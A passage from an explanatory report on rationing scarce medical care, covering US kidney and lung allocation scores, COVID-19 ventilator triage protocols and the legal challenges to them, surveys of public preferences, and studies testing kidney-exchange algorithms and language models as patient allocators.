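| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

In 2024, only 14.8% of second kidneys went to the hospital that had just taken the donor's first. That hospital would be an obvious choice if the aim was to find one willing to accept a doubtful kidney. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, and that their data do not show whether one kidney of a pair was damaged. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from Wisconsin, also lacked standard data on why kidneys were allocated out of sequence.

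For the 22.6% of kidneys placed outside the list order, the official priorities had much less influence than the choices of a procurement organisation and a hospital. Those kidneys did not necessarily go to the wrong people, because hospitals might have wasted some of them otherwise. Over five years, about 1,000 of them came from the best fifth, which longevity matching was supposed to direct. People had argued for a decade over who should come first for those kidneys, but the resulting priorities did not determine where a procurement organisation sent them once it left the list.

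OPTN's kidney committee wrote a formal procedure for placing difficult kidneys quickly, but HRSA sent it back for revision in July 2025. A new working group then drafted another version, a definition of what counts as an offer, and ways to improve compliance. HRSA commented on these drafts, and the group was considering the comments in February 2026, according to OPTN (2026).

### The 2026 change to the lung score

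OPTN had already introduced continuous distribution for lungs in 2023. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021) describes a plan that based a quarter of the points on a patient's chance of surviving on the waiting list and another quarter on expected survival after a transplant. According to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths among people waiting. But more lungs were also allocated out of sequence after the change, and HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) gives this as the reason for revising the score.

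On 20 November 2025, OPTN's board voted to take five points from features that make a patient hard to match, such as height, blood type and antibodies, and give them to "placement efficiency", which favours patients closer to the donor. Efficiency now counts for 15 points. The board used an emergency procedure that let it act first and invite public comment within six months. The new weights were in force by May 2026, and comments stayed open until 3 July.

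Patient groups objected to both the process and the likely effects. In a letter that 17 other groups supported, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board had overridden the unanimous opposition of OPTN's lung committee. It cited modelling the committee had discussed, in which the change increased waiting-list deaths, especially among patients who are hardest to match. It also argued that the problem of lungs going out of sequence had largely resolved itself.

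HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) expects the change to shorten journeys and improve compliance but not to end out-of-sequence allocation. The argument for the change is that a carefully balanced score does little for hard-to-match patients if procurement organisations stop following it. This is a reasonable argument for making the score easier to follow, but a weaker one for taking the points from patients who already have the fewest suitable donors. It also doesn't explain why the board could not have asked for comments first.

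One procurement organisation, LifeLink of Florida, commented to HRSA that out-of-sequence allocation deserved attention. Many of the comments that HRSA published repeat the same paragraphs, which suggests an organised campaign, so their number is weak evidence of wider opinion. They still raise a useful objection, which the board could have heard before patients' scores changed. In the 2022 kidney exercise, nearness had ranked last of eight features. That exercise concerned a different organ and mostly reflected the views of professionals, but its result was a warning that giving nearness more weight would need explaining.

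## Testing a rule against rights: ventilator triage in COVID-19

OPTN debated kidney allocation for a decade, but when COVID-19 overwhelmed intensive care units in northern Italy in early March 2020, health authorities elsewhere had weeks at most to decide who would get a ventilator if supplies ran out. Some already had a triage protocol, a written procedure for ranking patients when there is not enough treatment for everyone who needs it. In the United States, *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on ventilators in only 26 states, and that guidance varied widely.

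### How a triage protocol works

The protocol that Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017), in *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, proposed for their state is a useful example because they consulted the public before writing it. It applies only when the governor has declared an emergency and hospitals have no other way to find more ventilators. A triage team then works through four steps:

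1. **Exclusion criteria:** a few conditions rule a patient out, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to treatment or an advanced, irreversible neurological condition.
2. **Organ-failure score:** the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates how badly the patient's organs are failing. The team converts it into one to four points, with more points for a higher risk of dying in hospital.
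3. **Long-term survival:** a patient gets three more points if other illnesses are likely to cause death within a year, even if intensive care succeeds.
4. **Tie-breakers:** the lowest total comes first. If totals are equal, the team compares age bands (0–49, 50–69, 70–84, and 85 or over), and if those are equal too, it leaves the decision to chance.

The third step can reverse the order of two patients:

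| | Patient with advanced cancer | Patient with no other severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 7 | 10 |
| Points for organ failure | 1 | 2 |
| Place if only these points count | First | Second |
| Points for long-term survival | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |
| Place under the full protocol | Second | First |

The patient with cancer is more likely to leave hospital alive but less likely to be alive in two years. Which patient should have priority depends on whether the aim is to save lives or years of life, and the protocol has both aims.

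One of the framework's sample cases compares a 45-year-old with a SOFA score of 15, in the band most likely to die in hospital, with a 74-year-old who has metastatic cancer but a score of 7, in the band least likely to. Both get four points, so age breaks the tie and the 45-year-old gets the ventilator. This could still save more years of life, since a small chance of several decades may amount to more expected years than a large chance of several months. But it is the wrong choice for saving the most lives, which is the framework's other aim.

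Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues limited the third step to illnesses likely to kill within a year. Poor people and people of colour are more likely to have several serious illnesses, partly because they have had worse medical care. A protocol that added points for each illness would penalise them again.

Every patient who gets a ventilator has a trial period, which might be four days for a new respiratory disease. Patients who get worse or don't improve gain points, and the team can then give their ventilator to someone else.

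### What participants accepted in Maryland

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers held 15 forums across Maryland, eight for the general public and seven for health and disaster workers, with 324 participants in all. Experts explained how an influenza pandemic could exhaust the supply of ventilators, and small groups discussed six principles for sharing them out. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, give the answers of 310 participants to a question about how often each principle should be used:

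| Give priority to | Often or always | Never or rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the current illness | 71% | 8% |
| Those likely to live longest | 56% | 16% |
| Those with value to others in a pandemic | 48% | 21% |
| Those who have lived through the fewest stages of life | 30% | 28% |
| Those who arrive first | 21% | 48% |
| The winners of a lottery | 4% | 82% |

The framework follows the two most popular principles and departs from some of the others. It breaks final ties by lottery where possible, although the lottery was by far the least popular idea. This departure is smaller than it seems because participants judged the lottery as a way to allocate ventilators, not as a last resort between otherwise equal patients.

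The framework gives health workers no priority, although nearly half of participants would often or always favour people who are useful in a pandemic. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues hold that contribution to society should not affect priority. Yet they give adults under 50 the same priority as children partly because children and elderly relatives depend on those adults, which is itself a judgement about social role.

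Participants found it hardest to accept taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Asked whether this is ever right when both need it to survive, 63% said yes, 22% said no and 15% were unsure. Medical ethicists generally see no moral difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment, but many participants saw one. The framework still allows withdrawal, because a hospital that never reallocates ventilators has none left for later patients, however good their chances, but it recommends great caution.

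The organisers also did not adopt every view they heard. Some participants wanted prisoners to have the lowest priority, and some did not want people from West Virginia or Pennsylvania to use Maryland's ventilators. According to the framework, public views alone cannot settle what ought to be done.

When the researchers repeated the exercise with 30 people in Central Texas, the two survival principles again ranked first and the lottery last. 62% accepted withdrawal. Texans talked more about family, including whether a patient was a mother. Support for considering years of life was less widespread elsewhere. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies and reports that groups consulted in Minnesota and Canada did not want life expectancy to affect who gets a ventilator.

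Other states had consulted people too. Romney, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, examined 31 state plans and found that 21 provided for continuing engagement, education and communication with the community and health workers. That category is broad, and few of those plans probably drew on anything as thorough as Maryland's forums.

### Surveys during the pandemic

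Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed 763 British adults online in May and June 2020. Respondents imagined being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who differed in only one way. They could choose either patient or toss a coin. Large majorities favoured the patient with the better chance of survival, the longer life expectancy or the shorter expected stay on the ventilator. When the chances of survival were 51% and 49%, about half tossed the coin.

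Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked a different kind of question. In November and December 2020, 505 British adults read a list of 30 features and said whether each should count for a patient, against the patient or neither. On some features, the two surveys seem to describe different countries:

| Feature | Choosing between two patients | Rating one feature |
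|---|---|---|
| Low chance of survival | 72–93% chose the patient with the better chance | 51% counted it against the patient |
| Older age | 71–79% chose the younger patient | 21% counted it against the patient |
| Frailty | 60–69% chose the less frail patient | 33% counted it against the patient |
| Disability | 74% chose a patient with no disability over one with a profound learning disability | 20% counted it against the patient |

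(The ranges leave out pairs of patients who differed only slightly.)

Part of the gap on disability comes from the extreme case in the first survey. In its other three disability questions, about 40% of respondents chose to toss a coin and a similar share chose the less disabled patient. But the form of the question probably matters more. People who rate a single feature may respond with sympathy, and 28% of them thought that a low chance of survival should count in a patient's favour. People who compare two patients can see how favouring one would disadvantage the other. Triage teams have to choose between patients, so the comparison format is closer to their job. Rating single features is closer to what a court or regulator does when it examines a written rule about what counts against someone.

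Both sets of percentages should be treated as approximate. When Wilkinson and colleagues asked respondents to choose between two patients who differed only in race, 66% tossed the coin, 18% chose the white patient and 16% chose the Black patient. About a third therefore chose a patient even though the survey gave them no medical reason to. The researchers also excluded 351 people for inattention or haste, almost half as many as they included in the results.

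Of the respondents, 63% chose a health worker over someone who worked from home. In the second survey, 67% would favour a health worker who caught COVID-19 from patients, but only about 45% would favour one who did not treat COVID-19 patients. The difference suggests that people wanted to reward those who had taken a risk, as well as to keep hospitals staffed. Respondents favoured parents even more strongly, with 80% choosing a patient with three young children over one with no dependents.

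American surveys found less support for some of this. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a 2020 survey by Buckwalter and Peterson in which respondents supported saving the most lives, opposed ranking patients by social importance, and were ambivalent about moving ventilators between patients. In another survey, by Huang and colleagues, older people did not at first favour giving priority to the younger patient, but did after imagining that they might be either the younger or the older one.

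In the largest related experiment, 15,536 adults in 13 countries chose who should be vaccinated first against COVID-19. Each made eight choices between two imaginary people, who varied in occupation, age, income, risk of dying from COVID-19 and risk of catching and spreading it. In all 13 countries, people favoured key workers and those at high risk, and in most they favoured people on low incomes. Nearly everywhere they also preferred older recipients to a 25-year-old, whereas most people in Parra-Mujica and colleagues' 12-country survey had chosen a 55-year-old over a 75-year-old. An agency could not apply priorities from a vaccine survey to ventilators, because a vaccine prevents an illness that is more dangerous to the old, and vaccinating a bus driver also protects passengers.

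### Civil rights complaints in the United States

In March 2020, without waiting for surveys, two disability groups, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and the national charity The Arc, complained to the Office for Civil Rights at HHS, the federal health department, about Alabama's 2010 criteria for allocating ventilators. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the criteria allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia. They also seemed to allow exclusion by age.

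The office issued guidance on 28 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* summarises it as saying that hospitals could not put disabled or older people at the back of the line. On 8 April, HHS announced that Alabama had agreed to remove the criteria from its websites and to avoid fixed age limits and provisions that singled out particular disabilities. The state had published new guidelines in February, but the old ones were still online and it was unclear which applied.

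HHS closed the case without finding Alabama liable, so no court ruled on what the law forbids. The agreement still showed other states what the office would object to. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month. Tennessee and Utah followed in the summer, as HHS reported in *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) and *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). Utah went further than Alabama and also stopped using long-term life expectancy to rank patients.

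According to JD Supra (2020), a legal news site, advocates also objected to the organ-failure score, SOFA, because they were concerned that it misjudges disabled people who are otherwise healthy and likely to survive. Part of the score tests whether patients can speak and move on request. Someone with cerebral palsy may always do badly on that part, but this is a poor guide to her chance of surviving pneumonia. A hospital can correct for this by comparing each patient with their own usual condition.

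People who depend on a ventilator at home had a different fear, that a hospital would give their ventilator to someone else if they were admitted. The New York Times' *U.S. Civil Rights Office Rejects Rationing Medical Care Based on Disability, Age* (2020) describes a protocol that allowed this during the crisis. Such a rule might save a stranger's life, but it also gives these patients a strong reason to stay away from hospital when they are ill.

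The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) reports that federal guidance called for an assessment of each patient and still allowed age as one clinical factor. OPTN's survival score for kidneys rests on a similar distinction between using age as one factor and using it alone. In both cases, the distinction may make little difference to a patient who is passed over because of her age.

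### NICE's frailty scale

England had no official national protocol. Officials considered a draft that scored patients by age, frailty and other illnesses, but rejected it, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. However, in a rapid guideline on critical care published on 20 March 2020, NICE told doctors to use the Clinical Frailty Scale to assess adults' frailty on admission to hospital.

The scale was developed for older people and depends largely on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needs help to wash and dress could therefore appear severely frail. Families and disability charities objected, and within a week NICE amended the guideline to say that doctors should not use the scale for younger people or anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism.

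The original guideline had a reasonable medical purpose, because frailty in old age predicts survival in intensive care. Its error was to apply the frailty scale to people who need help for reasons other than frailty. Wilkinson and colleagues' survey could not have revealed this error because it described frailty by its effect on daily life. When a majority chose the less frail patient, nobody could tell whether they were reacting to poor health or to dependence on others. Disabled people saw the problem at once because the scale would have misclassified them.

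### Germany's two rulings

In Germany, nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect them. Doctors were relying on their professional associations' recommendations, which ranked patients by their prospects of surviving intensive care. The complainants feared that hospitals would treat their impairments as a sign of poor prospects.

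The court decided largely in their favour on 16 December 2021, in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). Germany's constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the judges held that when lives are at stake, this obliges parliament to act against discrimination, including by doctors and hospitals. They left parliament to decide how.

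The court also said that a hospital may consider a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, because this does not involve judging what a life is worth. But ranking patients by long-term survival would regularly put disabled people with a shorter life expectancy last, and its goal would be the longest total lifespan instead of saving patients. This reasoning would make the third step in Maryland's protocol hard to defend, even with its one-year limit.

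Scoring systems can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent, and the judges did not condemn them. But the judges warned that a frailty scale may count against people simply because they need help, and that doctors may mistake a disability for an illness that lowers the chance of survival.

Germany's parliament passed a law in December 2022 that limited what doctors could consider. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), they could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to agree on each decision. The law also forbade hospitals to take intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. Most participants in Maryland and most British respondents would have allowed this in some cases.

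Doctors challenged the law, and the court struck it down. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's commentary, dates the decision to 23 September 2025, and the court published it on 4 November. The judges found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession. Only a valid law can do that, and they found that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one because the power to make such rules belongs to the states. Two of the eight judges dissented.

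The ruling did not reject the law's criteria. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, stressed that the court had not found the ban on reallocating treatment wrong in substance. The duty to protect disabled people still stands, but the national rule meant to fulfil it is void from the start. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. Berlin's government told the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it wanted to develop them with the other states. The subject was also on the agenda of the state health ministers' 2026 conference, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift 99. GMK*.

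### Quality of life and the cost of ignoring prognosis

Disability advocates argue that the majority's view of a person's quality of life should not determine whether she is treated. HHS took much the same position when it rejected Oregon's list in 1992. The advocates give two reasons. The first is that people without a disability misjudge what life with it is like, which an agency could correct by surveying disabled people instead. The second is that a person who values her life has as strong a claim to keep it as anyone else, even if the public judges its quality accurately. If the second is right, even an accurate survey would not make her quality of life a fair reason to refuse her a ventilator.

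Defenders of survival-based triage can accept all of this and still reply that ignoring prognosis costs lives, including disabled lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 patients need ten ventilators. Ten of them have an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator, the other ten have a 20% chance, and all will die without one. A lottery would save five people on average:

(10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 5

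Giving the ventilators to the patients with the better chance of survival would save eight. If four of the 20 patients are disabled, two in each group, a lottery would save one disabled patient on average and ranking by chance of survival would save 1.6. Even if three of the four had the poorer chance, ranking would save slightly more disabled patients on average than a lottery (0.8 against 0.7).

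The result changes if all four have the poorer chance. A lottery would then save 0.4 of them on average, and ranking would save none. So disabled people as a group can gain from survival-based triage, but those whose disability makes the acute illness more dangerous lose. The reply also depends on accurate predictions. If a score puts a disabled patient with an 80% chance into the lower group, the rule loses a life it was meant to save.

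This is a strong argument for using short-term survival and for checking how the score treats disabled patients. It does not support counting quality of life, because saving either of two patients with an equal chance of survival saves one life, whatever their disabilities. It also does not settle whether to count years of life, since saving the most lives and saving the most years can require different choices.

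### Which criteria survived

Of the triage criteria, the chance of surviving the acute illness withstood the challenges best. It had the most public support, the German court expressly allowed it, and American officials accepted individual medical assessments. Hospitals have to assess that chance for each patient and adjust their assessment tools when a disability would distort the result.

Exclusions for particular disabilities were dropped, as were fixed age limits in the American cases. NICE kept its frailty scale but applied it to a narrower group. Long-term survival became less acceptable as a criterion in Utah and in the German court's reasoning, although 56% of Maryland's participants would often or always have considered it and most British respondents chose the patient with more years to live. The conflict between public preference and equal treatment is clearest on this criterion,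 because many people support it for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

In May 2024, HHS wrote part of this into its general rules on disability, which forbid health programmes that receive its funds from denying or limiting treatment because of a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. The programmes also may not restrict access to care with any measure that gives less value to extending a life because of disability, which an ordinary QALY count can do. Doctors may still withhold a treatment that they judge would not work for the individual patient.

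The British Medical Association's 2020 guidance would have allowed priority for essential workers, on the ground that society needs them, when medical benefit could not decide between patients. Such priority was not at issue in the Alabama or German cases. The guidance listed workers in health care and services such as transport, water and electricity, but not people caring for children or elderly relatives. Chan and colleagues point out that their respondents' support for patients with dependents could support including carers. That would favour people for being needed at home as well as at work, and would give lower priority to patients who live alone or whose disability keeps them from caring for others.

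## Putting surveyed preferences into AI systems that allocate

Some allocation problems have too many possible solutions for people to compare. In a kidney exchange, for example, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors with one another. Exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best combination of swaps. Sometimes two combinations would help the same number of patients, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing between them.

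In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used a survey to decide how the algorithm should break ties. They chose which patient features would count, asked people to choose between pairs of patients, fitted a statistical model to the choices, and combined everyone's answers into one set of tie-breaking scores.

### From survey answers to a tie-breaker

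The researchers ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They first asked 100 people to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 people naming it as something to consider and 10 as something not to. Health habits such as diet and drug use came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9) and dependents (18 to 5). The researchers kept the top three. They had given age as an example in the question, which probably raised its count.

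Each feature then got two possible values, which made eight types of patient. Another 289 people chose one patient from each of the 28 possible pairs, with no option to give both equal priority. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds a pair.

To turn the 8,092 answers into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rate players from the results of their matches:

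chance of choosing A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
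| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, a respondent has a 1 ÷ 1.236 = 81% chance of choosing the first type of patient over the second. This does not mean that treating the first is four times as valuable, because the gap in scores will also be large if nearly everyone slightly prefers one patient. A person trade-off would have measured the strength of the preference, but the survey did not include one, so the researchers did not use the scores to choose between helping two patients and helping three.

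Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the combination of that size with the highest total score. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and two type B patients, aged 30 and 70, have type A donors. The first patient can swap with only one of the others. If those two both drink little and have no other illness, the 30-year-old scores 1 and the 70-year-old scores 0.070, so the 30-year-old gets the kidney.

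Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance when the algorithm ignored the scores, but the highest-scoring type was matched nearly twice as often as the lowest when it used them. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has type O blood. Evenly spaced scores in the same order produced almost the same matches, so the exact scores mattered little beyond their order.

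The scores do more than the term "tie-breaker" suggests, because ties are so common that the rule for breaking them can largely decide whether a hard-to-match patient gets a kidney. The ranking also put heavy drinkers below people with cancer in remission, which many transplant professionals would reject if the reason was blame. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights. They wrote that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, and should give respondents information such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

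### Keeping the disagreement

With a single set of scores, the 30-year-old who drinks little and has no other illness wins every tie, although some respondents preferred other patients. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the same answers to estimate how much the weights on age, drinking and illness vary from person to person. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, this version of the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that range and uses it to rank the patients who could receive the donor's kidney. Weights that reflect common views are drawn more often than those that reflect unusual ones.

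In simulations, recipients had an average rank of about 3.2 out of eight in the ranking drawn for their donor. The average was about 3.7 with a single set of scores and 4.1 when the algorithm ignored patients' characteristics. Some of this improvement is built in, because the simulations test the method against the same rankings it follows.

Drawing weights at random gives minorities some influence, which averaging does not. But a patient could lose a kidney because the weights drawn that day penalized drinking unusually heavily, and she might find that harder to accept than losing an open lottery. Freedman also describes the respondents as "assuredly not representative of society in general", and adds that even a representative sample would lack medical knowledge, so experts might need to correct the results.

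The best-known poll of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It had collected about 40 million decisions by 2018, and visitors tended to spare the young rather than the old. A year earlier, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had said that software must not distinguish between potential victims by age. More answers could not resolve this conflict, because the commission objected to considering age at all. The sample was also self-selected, so it did not represent any population, however large it was.

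### Do people have preferences that a model can fit?

These methods assume that people hold fairly stable preferences and that a simple formula can describe them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* by interviewing 20 American adults about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined advising a hospital committee, said which patient features should count, and then explained their choices in three comparisons.

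Half of the participants used features in ways that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. In an invented example, a model gives a patient one point for each year of life gained and two for each dependent. It therefore ranks a patient with two dependents above one who has a single dependent and would gain one more year. But some participants cared only whether a patient had any dependents, so they would have chosen the second patient. Others counted only young dependents. Others ignored waiting time until it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

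Four participants changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said more information might change their answer. People in the York discussion groups also revised their views once they had to explain them. A model fitted to first answers treats such changes as noise, although they may reflect a person's most careful thinking.

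Twenty participants are too few to show how common any of this is. Two of the three comparisons also came from an earlier study in which many respondents had changed their answers, so easier cases would probably have produced more stable answers. Still, the interviews are a good reason to check a fitted model against people's explanations as well as their choices. Keswani and colleagues think that each person may need a separate model, which would leave open how to combine them. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

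### Language models as allocators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can rank patients without a survey because their training has given them tendencies to favour some patients over others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They diverged on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients who had fewer.

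The models' answers also varied far less than people's. About 17% of people's answers differed from the most common one. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers differed from its most common one. When the researchers let respondents choose a coin toss, people did so fairly often and the models hardly ever did. In a further test, models agreed with people on cases where more than 90% of people gave the same answer, but often disagreed with the majority where people were divided.

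The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means training them further on a specific set of examples. They used choices by 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on 30 of each person's choices and had to predict the other ten:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Decision tree trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 54–58% correct | 69–77% | 78% |
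| Two options or a coin toss | 41–46% correct | 56–66% | 64% |

Fine-tuning brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependents closer to people's. It also taught them to toss coins, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. The best of them did about as well as a decision tree, which is much simpler and more transparent, so a language model seems to have little advantage for reproducing survey answers.

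Three of the same researchers later found almost the opposite behaviour. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 mostly newer models on two kidney patients who differed only in that one had a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Models that reason at length before answering made that choice 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. In the remaining cases, the models mostly left the decision to chance. They rated the patient with the habit about as responsible for it as people did, but rated it much more unfair to let the habit decide who gets the kidney.

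Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the first study to the scenario. The two patients had the same medical outlook, so the habit was relevant only as a reason for blame, whereas in the first study a model could have treated drinking as a sign that the transplant would go badly. The newer models give no weight to blame, which is close to the American Medical Association's position. Training them to match the public would move them away from that position, so a gap between a model and a survey is not always a fault in the model.

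But an allocator also needs to treat the same case in the same way each time, and other recent tests give reasons for doubt:

- **Who decides:** Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 dilemmas, and found that they generally favoured equal shares over priority for the greatest need. They put more weight on the patient's welfare or wishes when a doctor or the patient was deciding than when a committee was. Some of that is reasonable, since a committee is responsible for other patients too.
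- **Earlier answers:** Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models to divide priority between two patients, then added a social detail, such as that one had a lower income. In half of 32 comparisons, the effect of the detail depended significantly on whether the model could see its first answer.
- **Order and status:** Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 model make 30,618 choices between patients with equal need and prospects. It chose whichever patient came first on the page 77% of the time. After adjustment for order, it would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical white one about 81% of the time, and a patient with a high-status job over an hourly worker about 31% of the time.

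Gandhi and Balas made the model choose between patients, with no option to treat them equally, so their percentages may exaggerate its leanings, as forced choices do in surveys of people. But the model also scored each patient out of 100, and although it could have given equal scores, Indigenous patients averaged 17 points more than white patients.

### Comparison with the health care record

**Choice of features.** Health agencies have ruled out some criteria on principle, however popular they were. Freedman and colleagues left race out because most respondents considered it unacceptable. That was the right result, but it depended on who answered. Their rule was to consider any new feature that more people accepted than rejected. A patient's criminal record passed that test by nine to four and was excluded only because few people had mentioned it. Maryland's triage framework, by contrast,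 did not adopt some participants' wish to put prisoners last. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* instead tests models against established triage systems, partly because paid online respondents often disagree with one another.

A sample of 289 is no smaller than many in health economics, and the American kidney exercise of 2022 included only about four members of the general public. Reusing the same sample is a more unusual problem. Freedman took the second algorithm's preferences from the same 289 people, and Dickerson and colleagues used their answers again as the human standard for ranking the eight types of patient. Any peculiarity of that sample now affects all three studies. NICE, by comparison, replaced its values from the 1990s partly because the population had changed.

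When Shah and colleagues let people split a budget evenly, most did. The first kidney-exchange survey forced respondents to choose one of two patients, so we cannot tell from its scores whether they strongly preferred the young or reluctantly chose between people who seemed equally deserving. Later kidney surveys that offered a coin toss are an improvement.

**Averaging over disagreement.** Health economists disagree about whether to use means or medians, but a committee usually reviews their weights and can see how divided the public was. A model can hide such division by answering consistently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 doctors and 12 models 50 clinical dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten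 in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent where doctors disagreed. Because the models differed from one another, a patient could get a second opinion from another model, unless every hospital used the same one.

The American lung score, a published formula rather than a trained model, seems to be the closest that surveyed weights have come to everyday use. To prepare it, OPTN asked its lung committee and the wider transplant community to compare features in pairs. According to OPTN (2020), the two sets of weights differed from each other and from existing policy, and the committee set out to discuss the differences. The old score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant. OPTN records that participants wanted to change that balance, and the plan that followed gave the two equal weight. The survey influenced the formula, but a committee had to decide how much and could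 be asked to explain its decision.

**Appeals.** Patients can challenge a rule only if they can find out what it is. Patient groups could object when OPTN moved five points within the lung score because the points were public. A kidney exchange could publish its scores too, but Freedman and colleagues do not describe a way for patients to contest them. A language model has no list of scoring weights to publish. If its ranking can change with an incidental detail such as whether it sees its previous answer, as Gibson and colleagues found, then rerunning a case on appeal could reverse the decision even if no one had found a mistake in it.

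## Using public input to write rules for AI assistants

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude seldom ranks patients, but it constantly has to handle matters its users disagree about, such as whether to write political persuasion. Developers describe how they want their models to behave in a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI a Model Spec, and train the models to follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each run a study with about a thousand members of the public to learn what people would put in such a document.

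### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. But the researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused statements.

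Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into a constitution in four steps:

1. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or impossible to act on, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275.
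2. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, with about two-thirds in the larger one, and gave each statement a consensus score.
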